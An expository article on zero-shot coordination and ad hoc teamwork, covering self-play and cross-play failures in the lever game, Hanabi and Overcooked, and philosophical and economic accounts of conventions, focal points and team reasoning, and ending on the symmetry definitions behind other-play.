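# Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork: how agents work with partners they have never met

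## What is the problem, and why does training together not solve it?

Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork are two research problems in artificial intelligence about agents that have to cooperate with partners they have never met. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a program in a card game, a robot in a warehouse, a driverless car or a person. The partners share a goal, so nobody gains by cheating, but they can still fail completely. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor will pass each other if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, but they will collide if one comes from a factory where every robot keeps right and the other from a factory where every robot keeps left. Each maker could test its own robots together for years without seeing a collision, because they all follow the same rule.

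The corridor is a coordination game, in which players gain by making matching or complementary choices and more than one such combination is stable. A combination is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when no player gains by changing only its own choice. Keeping right is a convention, a regularity that each party follows because it expects the others to, though another regularity would have worked as well. The smallest coordination game has two players and two actions, a and b, and each player gets one point if the actions match and nothing if they differ. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses this game to point out that a player who has learned a and a player who has learned b both have optimal strategies but earn nothing when paired.

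AI programs have this problem because of how they learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. To learn a multiplayer game, it needs other players to practise with, and copies of itself are the easiest to get. Training or scoring agents with partners from the same training run is called self-play. It produced superhuman programs for Go, chess and poker. But a pair of agents trained this way also settles on its own conventions, which a stranger had no part in forming.

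### The terms

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action, given what it has seen and done so far. A joint policy is a set of policies, one for each member of the team.

The standard model of a cooperative task is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Several agents act over a series of time steps. At each step every agent gets its own partial view of the situation and picks an action without consulting the others. The actions together, with some chance thrown in, determine the next situation, and the whole team receives one shared reward. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write this as a list of ingredients:

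(N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Oⁱ}, Ω, μ₀, R, γ)

N is the number of agents and S is the set of possible states. Aⁱ and Oⁱ are agent i's possible actions and observations. P gives the probability of each next state, Ω determines what each agent observes, and μ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. R is the shared reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

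For two agents, a joint policy π = (π₁, π₂) has the expected return

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. Since π₁ and π₂ come out of the same training run, this number is also the self-play return, and self-play training looks for the pair that makes it as large as possible. Now run the training program again with another random seed, the number that fixes its chance events. The second run yields another joint policy, ρ = (ρ₁, ρ₂). The cross-play return seats one half of each pair with one half of the other, in both orders:

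XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ]

Ten training runs give a ten-by-ten table of scores, with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. The self-play–cross-play gap is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells.

The best response to a partner ρ₂, written BR(ρ₂), is the policy π that scores highest with that partner, meaning the one that maximises J(π, ρ₂). *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork, points out that nobody can compute it exactly in large tasks. Researchers therefore approximate it by training an agent with the fixed partner. Successful self-play produces two policies that are best responses to each other, but the training does not measure how well either one does with a third policy.

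### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a one-move game. Two strangers face the same ten levers and each pulls one, without talking. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A self-play learner controls both players, so it can make them agree on anything. It abandons the 0.9 lever and settles on one of the other nine, which earn the maximum of 1.0. A second run of the same program does the same, but nothing in the game steers it to the lever the first run picked. If each run is equally likely to end on any of the nine, the chance that both end on the same one is 9 × (1/9 × 1/9) = 1/9, so the expected cross-play return is 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random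 seeds, the self-play agents reached 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

Two agents that both pull the tenth lever get 0.9 every time, about eight times as much. That lever is unique, so two designers who reason alike can both identify it, but it is also the only lever that agents trained by self-play will never choose. Hu and colleagues based a training method, other-play, on this observation.

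The 1/9 figure assumes that the two designers share no labels for the levers. If both programs numbered the levers in the same order and broke ties in favour of the lowest number, every run would end on the same lever and strangers would always match. Hu and colleagues rule out such help because they want to know what agents can do with the structure of the task alone.

In MacQueen and Wright's account, agents that learn together can come to correlate their choices through their shared history, which acts as a mediator, as a traffic light does for drivers. Agents meeting for the first time have no shared history to coordinate them. MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's vulnerability as its return with its training partners minus its worst return with a specified set of new partners. In the lever game, a self-play agent whose new partners are other self-play agents has a vulnerability of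 1.0 − 0 = 1.0, which is its entire return with its training partners.

### Why the same method works in chess

These problems do not arise in chess. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can only improve that result. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge* that such a game may have several equilibria, but that these are interchangeable, so each player can follow its part of a different one without doing worse. In a coordination game the equilibria are not interchangeable, and partners who follow different ones can do badly together.

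*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small decision trees to show how an imperfect human affects an agent's score in competitive and cooperative games. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the branch where it expects 3 points, and the human's mistake raises its score to 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent takes the branch that yields 8 points if the human also plays well, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

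Some evidence suggests that training together can prepare agents for new partners. Mixed teams of people and self-play agents did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, both of which reward teamwork. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these results may come mostly from the agents' individual skill rather than from coordination. That is a conjecture, but it implies that a proper test needs a task in which a team cannot succeed through individual skill alone.

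### Two games for testing it

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold five cards each in games of two or three and four cards in larger games. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, or discards or plays one of their own cards. A hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens and points out every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card or finishing a stack recovers a token. If a played card comes next in its stack, it stays there; otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. After discarding or playing a card, the player draws a new one. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the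 team loses its third life, or one round after the last card is drawn. Each card in the stacks is worth a point, for a maximum of 25. Under the published rules a team that loses all its lives scores 0, although many studies count the cards it had already added to the stacks.

Hanabi is hard because hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, too few to identify all 25 cards it wants to play. People compensate by inferring why a teammate gave a hint. If they use one to point out a single red card, the card is probably playable, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners do this in their first game.

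Overcooked is a two-player cooking game that Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game of the same name. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and they aim to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. A player can step up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on what the player is facing. If both cooks try to enter the same square at once, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). Both see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is deciding who does what and who gets out of the way. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks bump into each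 other constantly. In Asymmetric Advantages, each side of the kitchen suits a different job. Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel around a loop, and in Forced Coordination neither cook can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can save time by passing onions across the counter instead of walking around it, though this strategy is not obvious.

### What goes wrong between strangers

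A cross-play score can be low because one of the runs produced a poor policy. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this case from policies that break down in unfamiliar situations and from conventions that clash. Conventions can clash when agents break a tie between equally good actions differently, or when they give the same signal different meanings. Unfamiliar situations, ties and signals should be treated separately because a method that fixes one may not help with another.

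Ties between equally good strategies cause the same problem as in the lever game. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots trained by self-play settle on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Swapping left and right is a symmetry, which is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the task unchanged. Longer training doesn't help, because it reinforces each robot's choice of side.

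Signals go wrong between new partners because self-play shapes the sender and the receiver together. Any code works as long as both use it, and there are many possible codes. Five colour hints, for example, can be matched to the five positions in a hand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card". Its partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card", a mistake that can lose a life. The hint correctly identified the cards of that colour, but the two agents had learned different extra meanings for it. Such a mismatch does more harm than giving no signal, because the receiver confidently acts on the wrong meaning.

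Unfamiliar situations cause failures even when partners have nothing to agree on. Gessler and colleagues show this with a toy problem they call the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons. Each press lights one of 2N bulbs, and whether the bulb's number is odd or even depends on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong. He can always work out the animal from the bulb's number, so one strategy works perfectly with every possible Alice. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play. Each Alice settled on particular buttons, each Bob learned only the bulbs that those buttons lit, and the pairs failed when they swapped partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten self-play Alices.

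Something similar happens in Overcooked when a person leaves plates on several counters. The agents that Gessler and colleagues tested stood still in a corner or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down again, although they could perform every step needed to make the next soup. A wider range of starting situations during self-play helped a good deal, raising the average cross-play return in Counter Circuit from 59 to 140. This would not help with the levers, where the learner has already seen every possible situation. A gap between self-play and cross-play returns therefore doesn't by itself reveal its cause.

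### The collapse in Hanabi

Bard and colleagues gave the first large demonstration in 2019. They proposed the game Hanabi as a challenge for the field and tested two existing learning methods on it, an actor-critic learner called ACHA and Rainbow, which had done well on Atari games. For the two-player test, they trained 50 ACHA agents independently, kept the ten best and added the best Rainbow agent. Every agent then played 1,000 games with every other agent and with itself.

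The agents averaged 20 points or more out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but only "slightly more than zero points" when playing with each other. Some scored almost nothing with any partner except their own copy. The results were similar in a four-player version, in which one agent joined three copies of another.

Bard and colleagues found that different ACHA runs had learned incompatible codes. One agent used colour hints to tell its teammate that the fourth card could probably be discarded. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Both codes worked well between agents that had trained together. They also tried to pair ACHA agents with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, but SmartBot crashed because it was written to assume that its partner followed the same rules, and ACHA made moves that those rules exclude.

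The result depends partly on the scoring, which gave a team 0 if it lost its third life, however many cards it had already played. A few misread hints are enough for that, and Bard and colleagues say this rule made a considerable difference when the partners were strangers. Also, not every learner invents a private code. Separate Rainbow runs converged on nearly the same strategy, mostly hinting ranks to show that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that Rainbow's short memory left little room for anything more elaborate.

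Hu and colleagues found the same contrast a year later with a stronger learner, the Simplified Action Decoder. They trained twelve models that differed in random seed and network design. The models averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. When Hu and colleagues also trained the learner to predict whether each card was playable or safe to discard, the self-play score barely changed, to 24.09, while the cross-play score rose to 17.65. Both versions trained purely by self-play, so self-play does not always lead to the collapse. The collapse depends on how much freedom the learner has to invent its own conventions, and it can't be predicted from the self-play score.

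Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had measured the effect before the Hanabi work, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They paired agents from separate training runs in small grid worlds and called their measure joint-policy correlation. They reported that agents overfitted to their training partners, and more severely when they could see less of the world. Their games mixed cooperation with competition. Hanabi is purely cooperative, and agents from separate runs still failed almost completely to coordinate in it.

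### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Researchers have pursued three goals in getting agents to work with unfamiliar partners, each based on a different assumption about who those partners are.

In zero-shot coordination the designer looks for a training method. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) sets out the procedure. The parties first agree on a learning rule, which takes in a task and puts out a joint policy. Each party then implements the rule alone, without so much as a shared random seed, and trains without contact with the others. Finally the agents meet in cross-play. If L is the rule and D the task, the goal is to

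choose L to maximise E[ XP(π, ρ) ], where π and ρ are independent results of applying L to D.

The partner is a stranger, but its designer used the same method and also wanted it to work with strangers. Hu and colleagues have in mind car makers whose vehicles meet in new traffic situations every day. The agents do not learn after they meet, though a policy can still specify different actions depending on what the partner does.

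Ad hoc teamwork asks for one good agent. The designer controls this ego agent and nobody else. With π_e for its policy and τ for the teammates' policies, the goal in *JaxAHT* amounts to this:

choose π_e to maximise E[ J(π_e, τ) ], where τ comes from a set of teammates that the ego agent did not train with.

Researchers hold back a set of teammates for testing and weight them equally. The teammates should be competent, but their designers need not have built them to work with strangers. The ego agent may work out during play what kind of partner it has. One example is a robot that joins an existing football team.

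Coordination with people replaces the set of teammates with human beings. If h is the policy that people follow, the goal is to

choose π to maximise J(π, h).

Nobody can write h down, so Carroll and colleagues approximated it. They recorded people playing Overcooked together and applied behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the copy as its partner. For testing, they cloned a second model, the human proxy, from recordings they had kept separate. This approach does not need people to play well or follow any agreed method, but it needs recordings and assumes that the next person will behave roughly like the people recorded.

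Researchers use the terms "zero-shot coordination" and "ad hoc teamwork" loosely. Wolski and colleagues use zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, in which the parties agree only on the algorithm. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) also includes partners from other algorithms. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses the term "zero-shot Human-AI coordination" and tests its agents with 73 people. Bard and colleagues (2019) used "ad hoc team play" mostly for cross-play between runs of one method, and their agents did not try to learn about their teammates. Gessler and colleagues treat fictitious co-play, which trains an agent against a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions, as a zero-shot coordination algorithm, while *JaxAHT* treats it as a tool for ad hoc teamwork. Readers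 therefore need to know who the partners were to interpret a score reported under any of these names.

The best choice among the ten levers depends on the partners the agent is designed for. If both designers aim for zero-shot coordination, their agents should pull the 0.9 lever. Treutlein and colleagues observe that an ad hoc agent whose teammates come from self-play should instead choose among the nine levers that pay 1.0. It will match only one teammate in nine, but the 0.9 lever would match none. With human partners, the agent should pull the lever with the highest expected payoff, which is the lever's payoff times the share of people who pull it. If the levers stand in a row and most people pull the leftmost one, the agent should too, so its designer needs to know something about how people choose.

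## How do people settle on the same choice without talking?

People who need to match each other usually follow a convention. Drivers in the same country, for example, all know which side of the road to use. Where no convention exists, people look for an option that stands out and hope that the other person notices the same one. Philosophers have mostly studied conventions, while economists have mostly studied how people choose without them. Both use game theory, but it doesn't explain on its own why people match as often as they do.

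### Conventions

Some conventions start with an agreement, but language can't have, because people who could not yet speak could not have discussed one. Bertrand Russell made this argument in 1921. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had already described how two men in a rowing boat keep time without promising each other anything. The philosopher David Lewis turned Hume's idea into a precise definition in his book *Convention* (1969), and most later work starts from it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007).

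One of Lewis's examples is the lantern signal of the American Revolution. A church sexton in Boston watches the British army and hangs one lantern in the belfry if the soldiers set out by land and two if they set out by sea. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and raises the matching alarm. In a signalling game like this one, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, the receiver has to act on it, and both want the action to fit the facts. The sexton has four plans, since he can hang one or two lanterns in each of the two situations, and Revere has four ways to respond. Only two of the 16 combinations always produce the right alarm: one lantern for land and two for sea, or the reverse. If the sexton follows one code and Revere the other, the alarm is wrong every time.

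Suppose that sextons and riders use the signal regularly. By Lewis's definition it is a convention if five things hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it. Every sexton hangs one lantern for land, and every rider reads one lantern as land.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way. Here, both sides want the alarm to be right.
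4. Everyone wants the whole group to conform, provided that at most one person doesn't.
5. Another regularity could have taken its place. Everyone would want the whole group to use the reversed code if at most one person didn't, and nobody can follow both codes at once.

The fourth condition asks for more than a Nash equilibrium, because it also requires that no player wants anyone else to change their choice.

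He adds that all five facts must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but it doesn't follow that any student knows the others know. The extra layers can matter because a sexton who knows the code may still hesitate if he suspects that Revere thinks the sexton has it backwards.

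Several critics find this too demanding. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated people who believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. They fail Lewis's test because they don't know an alternative exists, yet their language is surely conventional. Burge instead locates the arbitrariness in their history, since they could have learned a different language with about the same effort and it would have served them as well.

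Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis's definition of a convention leaves out the idea that people should conform to it. A social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though hardly anyone still sends them. Under Lewis's definition, the convention no longer exists because people no longer conform, but it still seems true that a guest ought to write. Lewis had already argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against both their own preferences and other people's, and others will reproach or distrust them for it. Gilbert replies that rational people could follow a Lewisian convention without ever regarding it as a norm, so the definition misses something she considers essential. Her objection is strong against Lewis's account of the ordinary concept, but weaker against his explanation of how matching expectations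 keep a solution in place, which is the part that matters for coordination.

### Why Nash equilibrium does not settle the choice

Lewis's definition describes a convention that already exists. Suppose two people have agreed to meet for dinner but haven't agreed where, and they can't contact each other. They have no convention to follow yet. Each can go to one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Both going to Luigi's is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to Fabio's. In a third equilibrium, each tosses their own coin to decide, and they meet half the time.

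Suppose two friends want to eat together but must each choose a restaurant without talking. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither person could do better by changing only their own choice, so both going to Luigi's is an equilibrium. But this doesn't help either friend choose, because neither knows where the other will go. The problem gets worse with more options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. All 100 ways of matching are equilibria, and choosing at random would succeed one time in a hundred.

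John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) tried to choose between equilibria by examining the payoffs more closely. Their two main criteria can conflict, as in this version of the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your partner's.

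| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 6 |
| You hunt hare | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because each hunter earns 9 there, compared with 6 in the hare equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which roughly means that hare is the better choice for someone unsure of their partner. If p is the probability that your partner hunts stag, hunting stag earns you 9p on average, while hunting hare earns 6 whatever your partner does. Stag is the better choice only if 9p > 6, so you need to be more than two-thirds sure that your partner will hunt stag. Harsanyi and Selten's formal test multiplies together what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product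 is (9 − 6) × (9 − 6) = 9 for stag and (6 − 0) × (6 − 0) = 36 for hare.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority where the two criteria disagree, but people in experiments often fail to reach the payoff-dominant outcome in such games. The stag hunt is also a problem for Lewis's definition of convention. A hare hunter earns 6 whatever the partner does and so has no reason to want the partner to hunt hare too, which means hunting hare fails Lewis's fourth condition. Hunting stag then fails the fifth, because it has no alternative convention. Seumas Miller argues that hunting stag could plainly still be a convention, and that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative.

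Evolutionary accounts replace the two calculating strangers with a population that plays the game repeatedly. In the economist H. Peyton Young's model, *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), people choose the best response to a sample of recent plays but occasionally make a mistake. Suppose each hunter looks at ten past choices by partners. In a population of stag hunters, four mistaken hare hunts in the sample are enough to make hare the better choice, because hunting stag then yields an expected 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, less than the 6 from hare. In a population of hare hunters, it takes seven mistaken stag hunts to make stag the better choice. If people err once in a hundred times, a given run of four mistakes has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and a run of seven has a probability of 1 in 100 trillion. In the long run, the population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, even though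 everyone would be better off hunting stag.

Young's model explains why a society might end up with the safer convention, and why neighbouring societies might have different conventions for a long time, since the runs of mistakes that overturn a convention are so rare. It is little help to two people who meet once and have no history to sample. Payoff and risk dominance don't help the two diners either, because both restaurants have the same payoff and the same risk, so any difference between Luigi's and Fabio's has to come from something else.

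### Focal points

People can settle on the same choice without talking by picking a focal point, an option they expect each other to choose because it stands out. Thomas Schelling described this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two hadn't agreed on a place and couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, though it was no better than any other meeting place if both people went there. When he asked at what time, nearly everyone chose noon. Similarly, when people try to name the same number, they often choose 1, 50 or 100.

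Focal points can also come from payoffs, earlier talk or precedent, and Schelling considered all of these. He departed from the game theory of his time by treating labels as relevant to the choice. In a standard payoff table, "Grand Central" and "the corner of 83rd and Third" are two rows with the same numbers, so anyone who works only from the table lacks the information that people use to choose between them.

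An option that stands out to one person may not help two people make the same choice. Someone asked to write down any date might choose their own birthday, but they would be unlikely to choose it when trying to match a stranger. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who picked an answer freely with people who were trying to match a partner, and the second group's answers were more concentrated. If people matched only because the same answers came to mind, the two groups would have answered alike.

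Economists measure this concentration with the coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group have made the same choice. If n people answer and m₁, m₂ and so on are the numbers who choose each option, the index is

CI = [ m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + … ] / [ n(n − 1) ]

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, provide data for an example. They offered students at the University of California, San Diego, $5 if they and an anonymous partner chose the same card from a set of three: James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin. The first two are little-known American presidents, and the third is a Chinese city. Each student shuffled their own cards first, so nobody could coordinate on "the first one". Of 75 students, 64% chose Tianjin, 21% Buchanan and 15% Pierce, which is 48, 16 and 11 people. So

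CI = (48 × 47 + 16 × 15 + 11 × 10) / (75 × 74) = 2,606 / 5,550 ≈ 0.47

Two students drawn at random would match 47% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone picked among the three cards at random. To compare sets of different sizes, researchers multiply the match rate by the number of options to get a normalised index, where 1 means no better than chance. Here the index is 3 × 0.47 = 1.41, out of a possible 3.

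### Two explanations, and the Hi-Lo game

One family of theories would explain why most students chose Tianjin by having people reason step by step from what others would do without thinking. In level-k theory, a level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If level-0 players tend to pick Tianjin, everyone above them will choose it too. Researchers have trained artificial agents level by level on the same principle.

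Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different account, team reasoning. A team reasoner starts by asking "what should we do?" rather than "what will my partner do, and what should I do about it?" They look for a rule that would serve both players well if both followed it, and then do their part. "Choose the odd one out" is such a rule because there is only one Chinese city. "Choose a president" is worse because it leaves two options.

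The Hi-Lo game shows why people thought a second account, team reasoning, was necessary. Two players each choose Hi or Lo. Each gets 10 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone finds it obvious that they should choose Hi, but (Lo, Lo) is also a Nash equilibrium. A player using individual best-response reasoning can conclude only that they should choose Hi if the other player does and Lo if the other player does. A team reasoner solves the game easily by identifying the outcome that is best for both players, (Hi, Hi), and doing their part in it by choosing Hi.

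Level-k theory also predicts that players choose Hi. If a level-0 player chooses at random, Hi earns a level-1 player ½ × 10 = 5 on average and Lo earns ½ × 1 = 0.5. A level-1 player therefore chooses Hi, and so do players at every higher level. A level-1 player would choose Lo only if level-0 players chose it more than 10 times in 11. In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2014) describe the best response to random play as a less exotic explanation of such choices than team reasoning, because it doesn't require a new theory of rational choice.

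The theories therefore make the same prediction in the simple Hi-Lo game, but adding a penalty separates them. Suppose a player who chooses Hi loses 20 if the partner chooses Lo, while the partner still gets nothing. Against a random partner, Hi now earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 on average and Lo still earns 0.5, so the level-1 player switches to Lo. The best outcome for the pair is still (Hi, Hi), so a team reasoner who trusts the partner to reason the same way keeps choosing Hi. That trust is a weakness in the theory, because the team reasoner loses 20 if the partner reasons differently and chooses Lo.

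### What the experiments favour

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested the theories with sets of labels in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, and about 50 people took part. According to Aharon and colleagues, who have since put the same questions to language models, some participants were told to pick any option, some to guess what another person had picked, and some to try to match a partner. Comparing guessing with matching can distinguish the theories, because someone who reasons from other people's picks should try to match on whatever they guess others will pick, while a team reasoner may choose an option that hardly anyone would pick for its own sake.

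In the Amsterdam experiment, one set of cities was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim is the only one that isn't a capital. Only 17% of participants guessed that another person had picked it, slightly less than the 20% that random guessing would produce, but 44% chose it when they had to match someone. The rule "choose the odd one out" explains this much more easily than a response to other people's picks does. In Nottingham, a similar set contained Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. There, 51% guessed that another person had picked Paris, and 61% chose it when they had to match someone, even though Calais was the odd one out. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, that the Nottingham experiment strongly supported cognitive hierarchy theory, and that how people reason depends on the context.

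Players in the two cities answered different questions, so the contrast may not reflect a difference between the Dutch and the English. Team reasoning is also flexible enough to explain the choice of Paris, because "choose the most famous city" leads there and is a good joint rule if both players would name the same city. The Mannheim result counts against level-k reasoning more clearly than the Paris result counts against team reasoning.

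People coordinated much worse when Gneezy and Rottenstreich replaced the obscure options with famous names. Given Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% of students chose Shanghai, and the normalised index fell to 0.98, no better than chance. The students could see which option was different, since 92% of a separate group chose Shanghai when paid to find the odd one out. When Tianjin replaced Shanghai, 80% identified it as the odd one out, but only 22% chose it when trying to coordinate, and the rest split almost equally between the presidents.

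| Set of three cards | Share choosing the city to match a partner | Share choosing it as the odd one out | Normalised index when matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |

Gneezy and Rottenstreich infer that people reason as a team when none of the options is famous, and that famous options lead them to guess what others will find appealing. The set with the famous presidents and Tianjin supports this best, because the two theories favor different cards there and more than three-quarters of the students chose a president. The other two sets are less clear. Tianjin was the most common free pick beside Buchanan and Pierce, at 48%, so a level-1 player would also have chosen it. Shanghai was the most common free pick in its set, at 40%, so under both theories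 a player who knows what others pick should choose it, but most of the students didn't.

### When the players want different matches

In all these experiments, the players cared only about matching. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested what happens when each player slightly prefers a different match. In one of their questions, two people in Chicago choose between the Sears Tower, then the city's most famous skyscraper, and the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, each gets $100 if they choose the same building. In the unequal version, the first player gets $100 and the second $110 if both choose the Sears Tower, and the amounts are reversed if both choose the AT&T Building. Crawford and colleagues also ran a game with real money, in which players chose X or Y. A match paid each player $5 in the equal version, and one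 player $5 and the other $6 in the unequal version.

Players often coordinated on famous or distinctive labels when their payoffs were equal, but even a tiny inequality made the labels much less effective, and players often failed to match. This seems odd because a player who insists on the extra $10 risks losing $100. Level-k reasoning offers an explanation. Suppose a level-0 player chooses the building that pays them more. If both players are at level 0, the first goes to the AT&T Building and the second to the Sears Tower, so they miss each other. If both are at level 1, each expects the other to be greedy and accepts the lower payoff, so the first goes to the Sears Tower and the second to the AT&T Building, and they miss again. They meet if one is at level 0 and the other at level 1. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* reports that failures varied in complex ways with the size of the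 payoff difference, which the paper takes as evidence for explanations of this kind.

A shared signal can settle such a disagreement. Suppose one diner gets 2 at Luigi's and 1 at Fabio's, the other gets the reverse, and both get nothing if they miss each other. If they randomise separately, in equilibrium each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They then meet on only four nights in nine and earn an average of ⅔ each. If both can see the same coin and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, they always meet and average 1½ each. Neither gains by ignoring the coin while the other follows it. Robert Aumann named this a correlated equilibrium, and some philosophers now prefer it to Lewis's definition of convention, with traffic lights as the standard example. But both diners must know that the coin is the signal. Strangers may not share that understanding, though they could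 develop it over repeated meetings.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied which conditions encourage team reasoning. Their games had three equilibria. Two were mirror images that players could not tell apart, so the best one for a team to aim at was the third, which was unique. People reasoned as a team more readily when the unique equilibrium divided the money more equally than the others, and less readily when both players would have earned more at either of the other two.

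The ten-lever game has this second structure, in which Faillo and colleagues found team reasoning to be weaker. A team reasoner would still choose the 0.9 lever, but a level-1 player, who expects a partner to choose at random, would choose one of the other nine, because each offers a one-in-ten chance of 1.0 rather than 0.9. People can reason their way to the 0.9 lever, but a designer who relies on a human partner to do so is relying on team reasoning in the kind of game where it is weaker.

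## Can agents agree by treating interchangeable options alike?

People reason their way to the 0.9 lever during play, but an artificial agent doesn't have to, because its designer can build that reasoning into training. In other-play, the method of Hu and colleagues, the designer specifies which options are interchangeable and sets up training so that a policy gets little reward if it depends on telling them apart.

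### Symmetries and the other-play objective

Formally, a symmetry φ of a Dec-POMDP maps the sets of states, actions and observations one-to-one onto themselves so that, in every case,

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

Ω(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = Ω(o | s, a)

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

Here s is the current state, a the joint action, s′ the next state and o what the agents observe. The three lines require that relabelling leave the transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards unchanged. The probabilities of the starting states must also stay the same.

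Φ is the set of all symmetries of a task. In the lever game, it contains the 9! = 362,880 ways of shuffling the nine levers with a reward of 1.0. None of them moves the 0.9 lever, since that would change a reward. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 symmetries. The ranks are not interchangeable, because players must build each stack in order.

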